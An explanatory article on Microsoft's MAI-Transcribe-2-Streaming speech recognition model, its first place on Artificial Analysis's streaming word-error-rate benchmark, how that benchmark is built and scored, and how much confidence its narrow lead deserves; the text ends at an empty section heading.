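# MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming: its first place on Artificial Analysis and the comparisons with ElevenLabs

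## Live transcription and Microsoft's release of 1 October 2026

MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is a speech recognition model from Microsoft AI, the arm of Microsoft that develops the company's own AI models. It turns speech into text while the speaker is still talking, which suits it to live captions, dictation and automated telephone assistants. Microsoft AI released it on 1 October 2026 and claimed first place for it in *Our first streaming transcription model debuts at no. 1 on Artificial Analysis* (2026). Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models from many developers, published the result in a post the same day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming claims the top speech-to-text accuracy spot* (2026) reproduces that post.

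Microsoft's announcement is time-stamped 12:17 p.m. New York time and Artificial Analysis's is time-stamped 12:19, so Artificial Analysis had presumably tested the model before the public launch. There is nothing improper in that, and it explains how the model could "debut" at the top of a ranking on the day it came out.

Claims about speed and price circulated alongside the ranking, and some compared Microsoft with ElevenLabs. Murphy wrote in *Building the interaction layer for AI* (2026), on the ElevenLabs blog, that the company started with AI voices and is now expanding into other ways for people to talk to software. ElevenLabs sells both live transcription and generated speech, so "faster than ElevenLabs" could refer to either product, and that ambiguity causes much of the trouble with the launch claims.

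### Batch and streaming transcription

In batch transcription, the model gets a finished recording, such as a lecture or a voicemail, and returns the text after processing all of it. In streaming, or real-time, transcription, the model has to produce words while the audio is still arriving, before the sentence is finished. Microsoft's developer guide *How to recognize speech* recommends real-time transcription for dictation, call centre assistance and captions at live meetings. Microsoft's documentation suggests batch transcription for a school that wants transcripts of its pre-recorded lectures.

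Transcribing a finished recording is easier than transcribing live speech, because later words often clarify an earlier sound. A streaming model must either transcribe without those later words or correct its text after they arrive.

Speed is also measured differently for the two versions. Microsoft AI's *MAI Transcribe 2*, the product page for both, gives the batch version's speed as an hour of audio in ten seconds, or 360 times the speed of talking, and the streaming version's as a delay of about 128 milliseconds. The batch speed doesn't help someone watching live captions, because no model can transcribe words before they are spoken. The relevant measure for live captions is the delay, which engineers call latency.

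A developer can also use a batch model for live transcription by waiting for a pause, cutting the audio there and sending the clip to the model. The drawback is that no text appears until the speaker pauses, and some people talk for a long time without pausing. Microsoft AI recommended its first transcription model for meetings, captions and dictation because of the model's low latency, although the company later described its approach in that period as "batch-first".

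### One sentence, from microphone to final text

Take a caller who rings a restaurant and says to the automated line: "Book a table for Tuesday at seven." (The example is invented; the delays below are the ones reported for Microsoft's model.)

The caller's device digitizes the sound and sends it in short slices over a connection that stays open in both directions. According to Microsoft's instructions for a live transcription model from OpenAI, which Microsoft also sells, the developer's software opens a session, sends audio as the microphone captures it, and handles the pieces of transcript as they come back. Microsoft's own streaming model works over a compatible connection.

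The model returns its first results a little over 100 milliseconds after it receives the audio, according to 李's article *微软上新三款语音AI模型* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. These first results are partial transcripts, which the model may still revise. For example, when a caller has only got as far as "Book a table for Tue", the model may transcribe it as "Book a table for two". When the rest of the word arrives, the model replaces "two" with "Tuesday". In live captions, viewers see this as a word at the end of the line changing into another.

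A live transcription system has to decide when a speaker has finished. A caller who says "seven" and stops may have finished or may only be pausing for breath before "thirty". A wrong decision either cuts the speaker off or keeps everyone waiting. Air Street Press' *Angelos Perivolaropoulos of ElevenLabs at RAAIS 2026*, an investor's write-up of a talk, lists two ways to handle this among the features of ElevenLabs' live model: voice activity detection, which detects whether anyone is speaking, and a manual control that lets the developer's own software tell the model to commit.

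Once the model commits to its text for the caller's sentence, that text is the final transcript and no longer changes. The time to final transcript is the number of seconds from the end of speech until that text arrives. Artificial Analysis measured 0.13 seconds for Microsoft's model, which is shorter than the gap most people leave between turns in conversation.

If the final transcript still had "two" where the caller said "Tuesday", one word out of seven would be wrong, a word error rate (WER) of about 14%. WER is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It counts every error equally, so dropping the "a" from the caller's sentence would raise the WER as much as getting the day of the booking wrong, though only the wrong day would matter to the restaurant.

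### What a voice agent does with the text

The restaurant's automated line is a voice agent, software that listens, decides what to do and answers aloud. Microsoft is selling its new models for voice agents that work in three stages. First, a transcription model turns the caller's speech into text. A language model then reads the transcript, works out what the caller wants and perhaps looks something up in a booking system. Finally, a text-to-speech model turns the written reply into speech. The caller hears the combined delay of these stages as one silence.

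Partial transcripts can shorten the silence. An agent that has "Book a table for Tuesday" can start checking Tuesday's bookings while the caller is still giving the time. According to 李, Microsoft's case for the model is that an assistant can begin reasoning and prepare its tools before the user has finished speaking. But if the partial transcript wrongly reads "Book a table for two", the agent starts the wrong search and has to discard the work or, worse, doesn't notice the error. Early text is useful only if it is mostly right, so Artificial Analysis scores the first partial transcript as well as the final one.

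Air Street Press makes the same point from ElevenLabs' side of the market. A model that gets the words right only after the fact can be excellent for subtitles but useless to a live agent. A fast but unstable model can lead the agent to interrupt the caller or act on a request the caller never made. The investor and the speaker both stand to gain if live transcription looks difficult and valuable, but the argument doesn't depend on their being impartial.

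Microsoft also released two text-to-speech models on the same day. MAI-Voice-2.1 is more expressive and supports 23 languages, while MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash gives up some of that for a shorter delay and a lower price. According to 李, Microsoft claims that fast transcription and fast speech leave an agent more time to reason, call tools and check its answer without slowing the conversation. On 18 November, Microsoft made voice agents generally available in Foundry, its platform for developers who build on AI models (Microsoft, 2026).

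### Microsoft's transcription models up to December 2026

The Superintelligence team at Microsoft AI built the first MAI-Transcribe model, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-1 Model Card* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, announced the model on 2 April in *Announcing 3 new world class MAI models, available in Foundry* (2026). Version 1.5 followed on 2 June, and Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) listed a streaming interface for live applications and voice agents among the next steps. MAI-Transcribe-2, also a batch model, came out on 3 September, and the streaming version followed on 1 October.

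MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming is no longer the newest model in the line. Microsoft's *MAI-Transcribe-2.5* (2026) announced a newer one, in public preview, on 3 December. That post recommends the new model for voice agents too, but reports its speed as one would for batch transcription, as an hour of audio in under six seconds.

24/7 Wall St. saw the October release as a sign that Microsoft has one less thing it needs from OpenAI, long its main supplier of AI models. That may be right, though Microsoft still offers customers OpenAI's transcription models alongside its own.

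### What the streaming model offers

The model transcribes 60 languages and detects the language continuously, so the developer doesn't have to specify it in advance and a speaker can change languages partway through. Microsoft AI publishes an average error rate on FLEURS, a public test that spans many languages, for the batch version but not for the streaming version. A buyer who wants live captions in Tamil or Estonian can learn from the page that the model supports the language, but not how accurately it transcribes it.

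Unlike the batch version, the streaming version also does not separate speakers (diarization), timestamp each word, or let developers supply a list of unusual names and technical terms to watch for. Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026), published two days after the release, left open whether the model could separate speakers, but Microsoft's product page now lists that feature as "No". These omissions matter little for a restaurant's telephone line, with one caller and one agent, but the missing speaker labels are a real gap for live minutes of an eight-person meeting.

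Developers can use the model in two main ways. One is a Realtime API, a programming interface that keeps a session open for as long as the audio lasts. Le Fil IA describes it as compatible with OpenAI's version, so a company already using OpenAI for live transcription should be able to switch without rewriting much code. The other is the software kit for Azure Speech, Microsoft's speech service within Foundry. The kit handles connections, retries and the flow of audio. People who only want to try the model can use the MAI Playground, a demonstration site. These details deserve a little caution because Le Fil IA used software to write its article from a report by the news site MarkTechPost, and no human read it before publication.

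### The claims made for the release

Four claims came out of the launch, and they do not all have the same backing.

- The model took first place in Artificial Analysis's streaming ranking. Microsoft AI has this in the title of its announcement, and Artificial Analysis's own post confirms it, for final transcripts and for first partial transcripts alike, with a word error rate of 2.5%.

- It is the most accurate real-time transcription model. Suleyman reportedly described it this way, which goes a step beyond the ranking, because a ranking covers only the models and recordings in the test. Microsoft has used the phrase loosely before. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) introduced the batch model in September, and further down the same page Microsoft put that model second in Artificial Analysis's accuracy ranking. Its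 first place was on FLEURS.

- Words appear on screen about twice as fast as with the closest competitor. Both 李 and Le Fil IA attribute this to Microsoft's internal tests, and neither names the competitor. Without the name, and without knowing when Microsoft started and stopped the clock, nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison.

- Something in the release is 55% faster and 60% cheaper. Suleyman reportedly cited these figures against rivals such as ElevenLabs, and it is easy to read them as a description of the new transcription model. 李 attaches both to MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, which generates speech and transcribes nothing.

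## How Artificial Analysis tests live transcription

Microsoft's claim to first place is based on tests by one small company, Artificial Analysis. Micah Hill-Smith and George Cameron started it as a side project in 2023, when Hill-Smith was building a legal research assistant and could find almost nobody who independently compared AI models on accuracy, speed and cost. The website went public in January 2024, and two years later the company had just over 20 staff, according to Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026), a podcast interview with the two founders. Artificial Analysis now says it has tested more than 500 models, and speech recognition is one part of that work.

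### Who pays for the rankings

Anyone can read the rankings for free. Artificial Analysis earns its money from businesses and AI companies. Businesses pay for data, reports and advice, and the company's *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a basic subscription at $417 a month per user. AI companies pay for private benchmarking, in which Artificial Analysis tests what they have built and shares the results only with them.

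Companies in the rankings can also be customers of Artificial Analysis. It invites AI developers to contact it about "private benchmarking and launch support". An advertisement in its *Q3 2025 State of AI Highlights Report* (2025) offered to strengthen a launch with "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". Microsoft and ElevenLabs both appear on the subscription page under the heading "Publicly Referenced By", which means that they have cited Artificial Analysis' results but doesn't show that either is a paying customer.

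Artificial Analysis has developers among its customers, which gives it a reason to keep them happy. Its policy bars developers from paying for results, changes to the method or a place on the website, but this doesn't remove that reason entirely.

A developer that wants a test before launch may give Artificial Analysis private access to a model, and that version could be better than the one customers later get. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that Artificial Analysis guards against this by opening accounts that aren't on its own internet domain and running tests through them without identifying itself. It calls this its "mystery shopper" policy. The policy matters for MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming because Artificial Analysis presumably tested the model before the public could use it.

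### A ranking for voice agents

Artificial Analysis' first transcription index, AA-WER, dates from September 2025 and covered only batch transcription. The streaming test launched in May 2026, according to the version history in the company's *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology*. The company announced it publicly on 2 June in *Announcing AA-WER Streaming, our new benchmark measuring streaming Speech to Text models* (2026).

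Artificial Analysis built the test for voice agents. Half the score comes from the kind of speech people direct at these agents, and timing starts when the speaker stops, because that is when an agent has to answer. The ranking is a less direct guide for a broadcaster captioning an hour-long debate, who cares more about the text that appears while people are still talking.

### Counting the errors

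The index is a word error rate. Artificial Analysis measures it against a reference, a transcript that people have checked against the audio:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S stands for substitutions (wrong words), D for deletions (missing words), I for insertions (added words) and N for the number of words in the reference.

Suppose the restaurant's caller rings back and says, "Please move our booking to Friday at eight." The model returns, "Please move booking to this Friday at ten." It dropped "our", added "this" and replaced "eight" with "ten". That is one error of each kind against a reference of eight words, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 8 = 37.5%.

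The software finds the alignment that needs the fewest edits, a number called the Levenshtein distance. Comparing the words by position would give a count of four, because the missing "our" shifts the words after it.

Insertions can push WER above 100%. If a caller says "yes" and the model writes "yes it is", the two extra words count as two errors against one spoken word, so the WER is 200%. Artificial Analysis weights each recording by its length, which keeps many short clips from distorting the average.

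Before counting errors, Artificial Analysis runs both texts through a normalizer, a program that removes differences of spelling and format. It started from the normalizer for OpenAI's Whisper model, which puts everything in lower case, strips out punctuation, drops "uh" and "um", and treats "twenty five" and "25" as the same. Artificial Analysis added rules for things people often say to agents, such as phone numbers, spelled-out names and clock times. Differences that change the meaning still count, so a model that writes "50" for "$50" gets an error. Missing full stops and capitals aren't counted as errors, though they matter a good deal to someone reading captions.

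### Eight hours of English

Batch and streaming models face the same three sets of recordings.

| Recordings | Content | Amount | Weight | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA-AgentTalk | Scripted speech, mostly to voice agents and other software | 469 clips, about 250 minutes | 50% | No |
| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 clips, about 119 minutes | 25% | Yes |
| Earnings22 | Companies' calls with investors | 6 calls, about 115 minutes | 25% | Yes |

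Each dataset's weight is close to its share of the audio. AA-AgentTalk makes up about 52% of the 484 minutes, so pooling all the recordings would give almost the same index. All the audio is in English, so the ranking covers only one of the 60 languages Microsoft lists for its model.

Artificial Analysis made AA-AgentTalk itself and withholds it from developers. *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes how the company recruited people to read prompts aloud on their own devices, in their own surroundings. Two-fifths of the material resembles calls to a support desk, a receptionist or a booking line, and the rest ranges from instructions for coding assistants to insurance jargon. The readers cover 17 accent groups, and about 30% of the recordings have background noise. In one published sample, the speaker corrects an account number halfway through. Artificial Analysis chose the 469 clips from about 1,300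 and checked every transcript by hand.

The speakers are still reading from a script, and readers mostly don't hesitate, start again or talk over the agent as real callers do. Nearly two-thirds of the recording devices are laptops and fewer than a fifth are phones, which is an odd mix for a test of telephone agents.

In *VoxPopuli*, Wang, Rivière and colleagues (2021) matched recordings of the European Parliament from 2009 to 2020 with the transcripts on the Parliament's website. They warned that some transcripts were incomplete. Their automatic filter removed the worst cases but kept clips whose text differed from a speech recognizer's output by up to a fifth of the characters.

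Del Rio, Ha and colleagues (2022) gathered 125 calls, 119 hours in all, from companies in 27 countries for *Earnings-22*, to show how accents affect speech recognition. Artificial Analysis bases a quarter of its index on six of those calls, which cannot represent all 27 countries.

### Correcting the references

The reference transcripts for both public sets contained mistakes. In one VoxPopuli clip, the speaker begins "Thank you Mr President", but the original transcript has only "Mr President", so models that correctly included "Thank you" lost marks. Artificial Analysis corrected the transcripts by hand to match what the speakers said, including repetitions and bad grammar. It dropped a third public set, the AMI collection of meeting recordings, because the transcripts needed too many judgement calls.

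The corrections lowered models' error rates by an average of 3.5 percentage points on VoxPopuli and 5.6 on Earnings22. Both drops are larger than the best models' remaining error rates, 1.7% and 4.1%. With the old references, much of the apparent difference between good models may have been noise.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) offers some outside support for the corrections. The researchers work at Hume AI, itself a voice AI company. They used a panel of four speech models to look for mistakes in the VoxPopuli references, and Artificial Analysis had corrected 93% of the mistakes that the panel agreed on. They estimate that about 3% of the reference words are wrong, so a model could only get an error rate below 3% on the uncorrected set by copying some of the mistakes.

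### From three scores to one

Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) gives the separate scores for one of Microsoft's batch models: 2.0% on AA-AgentTalk, 1.6% on VoxPopuli and 4.0% on Earnings22. The index is their weighted average:

0.5 × 2.0 + 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.25 × 4.0 = 1.0 + 0.4 + 1.0 = 2.4%

The six earnings calls added as much to the index as all 469 AA-AgentTalk clips of people speaking to voice agents, because the model made mistakes twice as often on the calls.

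Scores from different months are not comparable to a tenth of a percentage point. ElevenLabs' batch model Scribe v2 scored 2.3% in February 2026 and 2.2% in June. Artificial Analysis revised the normalizer twice between those dates, which alone may account for the change.

### One clip through the streaming test

Artificial Analysis sends audio at the speed of speech, so the model can't receive the end of a sentence early. The audio normally goes out in 20-millisecond slices, so a three-second request such as "Book a table for Tuesday at seven" would take 150 slices. For the long earnings calls, most runs use pieces of about 30 seconds, cut at a break in the speech where possible. The software joins the transcripts before it counts the errors.

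A separate program, Silero VAD, detects the end of speech. Artificial Analysis then sends the model a signal to commit its text, and starts timing once it has sent both the signal and the audio up to that point. The time to first partial ends when the first partial transcript after the signal arrives, and the time to final transcript ends when the next final transcript arrives. Both times include network delay.

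The software scores the text at the same two moments. It adds the new partial or final text to what the model had finalized earlier in the clip, then compares the result with the reference transcript. If the model finalized its last words before Silero VAD detected the end of speech, Artificial Analysis uses that final transcript.

Artificial Analysis gives models that don't accept a signal to commit two seconds to produce a final transcript on their own. If none arrives, it uses the first partial transcript that comes after the two seconds, or the latest earlier one if no more come. A slow model can therefore be scored on text it would still have corrected.

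The signal treats all models equally, and many developers of voice agents do run a separate detector in this way. But it means the test leaves out a hard part of the job, which is deciding when the caller has finished. In the launch results, Artificial Analysis listed Cartesia's Ink-2 model twice. With its own detection of sentence endings, Ink-2 had an error rate of 3.59% and took 0.21 seconds. With an outside signal, it had an error rate of 3.66% and took 0.09 seconds. In a working agent, any time spent detecting that the caller has stopped adds to the measured delay.

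For the partial score, Artificial Analysis scores only the first partial transcript after the speech has ended, when the model has already received every word. Mistakes in earlier partial transcripts don't count, so a model would not be penalized for showing "Book a table for two" before correcting it to "Book a table for Tuesday".

A low error rate on first partials therefore means that the text is right almost as soon as the caller stops. It doesn't measure how often the text changed before that, which is what matters to an agent that starts work in mid-sentence. Microsoft's model had equal partial and final scores in October, and Le Fil IA concluded from this that an agent can begin reasoning before the user has finished. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the results of this test.

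### Why batch models have their own ranking

The batch and streaming tests use the same recordings and counting rules, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how much less accurate live transcription is. In June 2026, ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 had an error rate of 2.2% on finished recordings, and Scribe v2 Realtime had 3.6% live. Part of that gap presumably comes from having to transcribe speech before hearing the words that follow, though the two models may differ in other ways.

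A single ranking of batch and streaming models would still be misleading, because batch models would take most of the top places even though they are poorly suited to live agents. Artificial Analysis also tests the two types under different conditions. Batch models normally get each 14-to-22-minute earnings call whole, while streaming models mostly get it in half-minute pieces. In June, Artificial Analysis split the calls for every streaming model, but it has since let some take them at full length where that suits the developer's service better. There is also no common measure of speed for the two types.

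First place in the streaming ranking therefore means first among live models. Despite its name, Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview led the separate batch ranking in June, with an error rate of 1.7%.

### Public recordings and the risk of training on the test

Half of the index comes from recordings that anyone can download, and Artificial Analysis has also published its corrected transcripts of them. A model trained on those recordings can score well on them without being any better at transcribing new speech.

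This needn't involve cheating. Del Rio and colleagues released Earnings-22 as a test, but other researchers have since used parts of it for training. *MDM-ASR* (2026), for example, assigns 105 hours of it to training, along with 523 hours of VoxPopuli. Researchers who do this set some recordings aside for their own tests, but Artificial Analysis's six calls may not be among them.

Lebryk and colleagues found signs of the problem in 11 openly available speech models. Where the VoxPopuli reference is wrong, they checked whether each model's transcript matched the speech or the faulty reference. The six models with the best VoxPopuli scores also copied the most mistakes, between 18% and 30% of them. No model with an error rate of 6.5% or more copied over 10%. When a generic synthetic voice read the same words, many of the models copied far fewer mistakes, so the copying evidently depended on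 the sound of the test recordings.

The cause remains unclear. In the version of VoxPopuli on Hugging Face, 40% of the speakers in the test portion also appear in the training portion, but the models copied no more mistakes for those speakers than for the others. Microsoft made Phi-4-Multimodal, one of the models that copied mistakes the most, but the study didn't include any of Microsoft's MAI-Transcribe models.

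Under Artificial Analysis's corrected references, a model that leaves out "Thank you" now gets an error. Google's Chirp 2 was the only model whose VoxPopuli score got worse after the corrections. It may have learned the old mistakes, but Artificial Analysis's choices about what to correct could also have hurt its score. The corrections don't penalize a model that has learned the right words from the recordings themselves.

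The advantage may be small. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found text from two other public speech tests in the data used to train language models. Speech recognizers built on models trained with that text had only slightly different error rates from those built on models trained without it. But neighbours in Artificial Analysis's ranking are often only a few tenths of a percentage point apart, so a slight difference could change their order.

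AA-AgentTalk is the main protection against models gaining an advantage from the public test recordings. Artificial Analysis publishes its AA-AgentTalk scores separately, so readers can check whether a model does as well there as on the public recordings. MAI-Transcribe-1.5 came second on VoxPopuli, fourth on Earnings22 and fifth on AA-AgentTalk. That order could mean that the public recordings helped the model, or simply that it was better suited to formal speeches.

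Withholding the recordings has limits too. To test a model that runs on a developer's servers, Artificial Analysis has to send the audio there, although the developer doesn't get the reference transcripts and may not recognize the test. Developers can also train on similar material. The private recordings that Hugging Face added to its own speech ranking in May came from two companies that sell training data, and Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) acknowledges this problem. Hill-Smith told Latent Space that once everyone watches a test, developers work towards it, and scores can rise faster than the models improve for their users. The only remedy Hill-Smith offered was to keep building new tests.

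## First place for accuracy

Artificial Analysis added MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming to its AA-WER Streaming index on 1 October 2026 with a word error rate of 2.5%, or about one mistake every 40 words. The model came first on both final transcripts and the first partial transcripts after the end of speech, with the same error rate on each.

Reports disagree about how many models were ranked. 李 and Le Fil IA both put MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming first of 38, while DoNews' *微软发布实时流式语音转写模型MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming* (2026) puts it first of 28. DoNews carries a notice that an AI model generated its text. Software also wrote Le Fil IA's article, but the article was based on a MarkTechPost report, and 李 independently gives the same number. The right figure is therefore almost certainly 38, and DoNews probably has one digit wrong. Even 38 may overstate the number of distinct models, because Artificial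 Analysis sometimes lists one model twice under different settings, as it did with Cartesia's Ink-2 in June.

### The closest rivals

李 and Le Fil IA give these error rates for final transcripts at the launch:

| Model | Developer | WER | About one error in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Microsoft | 2.5% | 40 words |
| Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 2.7% | 37 words |
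| Muse Voice Transcribe | Meta | 3.1% | 32 words |
| Ink Preview | Cartesia | 3.1% | 32 words |

ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime followed at 3.6%. Google's live model was further back at 4.0%, which Artificial Analysis had measured in August, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Google Gemini 3.5 Transcribe lands #5 on AA-WER* (2026).

Microsoft's first places on partial and final transcripts are closely related rather than separate wins, because most models' text hardly changes between the two. In June, several models had equal scores on both, according to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-WER Streaming* (2026). The exceptions included OpenAI's GPT Realtime Whisper, whose error rate fell from 7.5% on the first partial transcript to 5.1% on the final one. Microsoft's model scored the same on both, so it doesn't need that extra time.

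### How the lead changed hands

The streaming test began in May, and Cartesia's Ink-2 led the first published results with an error rate of 3.59%. Scribe v2 Realtime was just behind at 3.64% and led on first partials. Google's release on 26 August didn't overtake either of them.

The lead then changed quickly. Meta released Muse Voice Transcribe on 1 September, and judging by the scores, its 3.1% error rate presumably put it in first place, though Cartesia's Ink Preview has the same rounded score and could have been there first. SpaceXAI released Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 on 18 September with 2.7%, and 李 names it as the leader that Microsoft displaced. Grok had led for 13 days. Between June and October, the lowest error rate in the ranking fell by about 30%, from 3.59% to 2.5%.

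The leader in December is less clear. Microsoft AI still lists its model as number one on the product page, but companies are often slow to update such pages after losing a ranking. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* shows the current order in charts, with no leader or margin stated in the text. The last confirmed margin is therefore the 0.2 percentage points from October.

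At least two newer rivals have appeared since. ElevenLabs had Scribe v3 Live in service by 10 November, according to its notice *Scribe v3 Live outage* (2026). *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical post of 1 December from the French AI company Mistral, introduces Voxtral Transcribe Realtime 3. To match Microsoft's October score, ElevenLabs would have to cut its previous live model's error rate by about 30%, and Mistral would have to cut its previous model's by more than half, from the 5.3% that Artificial Analysis measured in June.

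Cuts of that size do happen. 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026) reports that the Chinese start-up StepFun cut its error rate on finished recordings from 4.7% to 1.7% in a single release. The lead changed quickly in September, so it would be a little surprising if Microsoft had kept it for two months, though nothing published so far shows that Microsoft has lost it.

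### A lead of about 144 words

Grok was 0.2 percentage points behind Microsoft in October. A rough calculation illustrates how much confidence to place in a gap of this size, though it assumes a speaking rate and treats every word as either right or wrong.

Eight hours of audio at 150 words a minute comes to about 72,000 words. Microsoft's model, with an error rate of 2.5%, would make 1,800 mistakes, and Grok, at 2.7%, would make 1,944. The difference is about 144 mistakes, or one every 500 words, which is roughly every three minutes of continuous talking.

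A different eight hours of similar speech would have given slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary from one such test to another. If every error were independent of every other, it would be:

√(0.025 × 0.975 / 72,000 + 0.027 × 0.973 / 72,000) ≈ 0.00084

The standard error is about 0.08 percentage points, so the gap is roughly 2.4 standard errors. If the two models were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear in about one in 60 tests, so Microsoft's lead would be statistically significant by the usual standard. Ink-2's lead over Scribe in June was 0.05 points, only about half a standard error, which is too small to be significant.

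But errors come in clusters, because a bad microphone or an unfamiliar accent produces many mistakes in the same recording. In an earnings call, a model that misspells the chief executive's surname will probably misspell it every time, so twenty such mistakes provide about as much information as one. If clustering left the 72,000 words with only as much information as 18,000 independent ones, the standard error would double and the gap would shrink to 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

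The six earnings calls are the main worry. They make up a quarter of the index, so a call of average length counts for about a twenty-fourth. If Microsoft's model had an error rate 4.8 points lower than Grok's on one such call and tied with it on everything else, it would lead the index by 0.2 points. A difference that large on one call is unlikely between two good models, but smaller differences on two or three calls could account for much of the gap.

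Giving a large weight to a small set of recordings can also make an index less certain than expected from its word count. In this test the effect is slight, because each set's weight is close to its share of the audio.

Rounding matters more, because a published 2.5% could be anything from 2.45% to 2.55%, and 2.7% anything from 2.65% to 2.75%. The true gap therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.3 percentage points, and a gap of 0.1 would be barely more than one standard error, even with independent errors. DoNews gives Microsoft's score as 2.50%, which would narrow the range a little, but its report probably miscounted the models, so it isn't a good source for the second decimal place.

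The comparison is stronger than the simple calculation suggests because both models transcribed the same recordings. Both probably got some of the same words wrong, such as mumbled ones, and shared mistakes cancel out of the gap. If 1,200 of the errors were common to both, Microsoft's model would have made 600 mistakes that Grok avoided, and Grok would have made 744 that Microsoft's model avoided. The standard error depends only on those 1,344 words, so it falls to about 0.05 points, and the gap is then nearly four standard errors.

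Clustering and shared recordings therefore have opposite effects, and we can't tell from the published scores which is larger. Artificial Analysis could find out from its results for each clip by randomly drawing clips from the test set thousands of times, with repeats allowed, and counting how often Microsoft's model stayed ahead. It already gives 95% confidence intervals for its main index of how well models tell speakers apart, but its methodology describes none for word error rates.

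Scores can also change for reasons other than sampling. Artificial Analysis measured 3.66% for Ink-2 in June when an outside program signalled the end of speech, and Le Fil IA gives the model 4.0% in October. If Le Fil IA copied the number correctly, Ink-2's score rose in four months by more than Microsoft's lead. Cartesia may have changed the model, or Artificial Analysis may have run it with different settings, though the benchmark's version history shows no change to the counting rules between those dates.

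Microsoft's model was probably more accurate than Grok on this kind of speech, but the evidence is not strong enough to rule out a tie. The evidence for its lead over Muse and Ink Preview is much stronger. That lead is 0.6 points, or about 430 words, and it would still exceed two standard errors if clustering tripled the estimated standard error.

### Microsoft's case for "most accurate"

Suleyman reportedly described the model as the most accurate at real-time transcription, and there is a decent case for that. An outside company ran the comparison under the same rules for every model, and half the score came from private recordings. Those recordings vary enough in accent and background noise that a model with poor accuracy on either would have been unlikely to reach 2.5%.

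Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Transcribe-2, the batch counterpart of MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, took first place on the multilingual test FLEURS with an average error rate of 5.2% across 60 languages.

The best support for the FLEURS result comes from a competitor, Mistral, which compared its new batch models with others on the 45 languages that all of them support. Its larger model beat those of OpenAI, ElevenLabs and Google but only matched MAI-Transcribe-2, and its smaller model did worse than both. Mistral would presumably have preferred to beat Microsoft too, so its finding is stronger evidence than another chart from Microsoft.

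Results for Microsoft's newest batch model, MAI-Transcribe-2.5, also suggest that the streaming model's first place is more than a fluke of one test. Microsoft reports that the batch model ranks first on a leaderboard from DavidAI, an outside organization that tests models on unscripted conversations between native speakers in 21 languages. It also reports that the model had the lowest error rate of any tested on WildASR, which measures the effects of noise, accents and varied language separately.

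All of this multilingual evidence concerns batch models, however. Live transcription is less accurate, and Microsoft's own scores on Artificial Analysis' English recordings give a rough idea of the difference. The error rate is 2.0% for MAI-Transcribe-2 and 2.5% for the streaming version, or a quarter more errors. The difference could be smaller or larger in other languages, particularly those in which a word's form depends on something later in the sentence. MAI-Transcribe-2.5 is also two months newer than the model Suleyman was describing, and Microsoft doesn't claim a place for it in the streaming ranking.

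### Live models outside the ranking

"Most accurate" also depends on which models Artificial Analysis tests. It chooses them for their "industry significance" and performance, and says it is still refining those criteria.

Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview may be a more accurate real-time model than Microsoft's, if it does transcribe live. It scored 1.7% in the batch ranking in June, well below Microsoft's 2.5%. eWeek's *Microsoft Takes on OpenAI and Google With 10-Cent AI Transcription* calls it a streaming model and ranks it ahead of MAI-Transcribe-2 for overall accuracy.

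The two scores aren't directly comparable, though, because test conditions differ between batch and streaming. Since Microsoft's model came first in the streaming ranking, Alibaba's either wasn't in it or made more errors there. If it wasn't included, Suleyman's claim hasn't been tested against it. If it made more errors, the claim holds, and the example shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it transcribes live.

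MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming ranks first only among real-time models. StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR, which took first place in the batch ranking in September, makes about a third fewer errors than Microsoft's live model on the same recordings. A newspaper transcribing an interview the next morning doesn't need live transcription, so it has no reason to accept the extra errors.

### Other languages

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 Model Card* (2026) describes Artificial Analysis' batch test as "English-only", and the streaming test is also English-only. Ranking first on the streaming test is therefore not evidence of the model's accuracy in the other 59 languages, and Microsoft's FLEURS scores cover only its batch models.

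Even the batch model's accuracy varies considerably by language. Microsoft gives it an average error rate of 3.4% on the "top 25" languages and 5.2% on all 60. If both averages come from the same test run, the other 35 languages average about 6.5%, nearly twice the rate of the top group. A customer who needs one of those 35 would want to see its error rate before relying on a general claim.

Rankings in English don't carry over reliably to other languages. Speko's *The Router for Voice AI* reports that four different models come first across nine languages, and that 11 of the 23 models it covers, including the one ranked first in English, have results only in English. Speko sells a service that picks a speech model for each language, so it profits if customers believe that no single model is best everywhere. Its table includes no Microsoft models. Microsoft's streaming model might still win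 in most languages, as the related batch models do on average, but someone would have to test it.

### Accents, noise and unscripted speech

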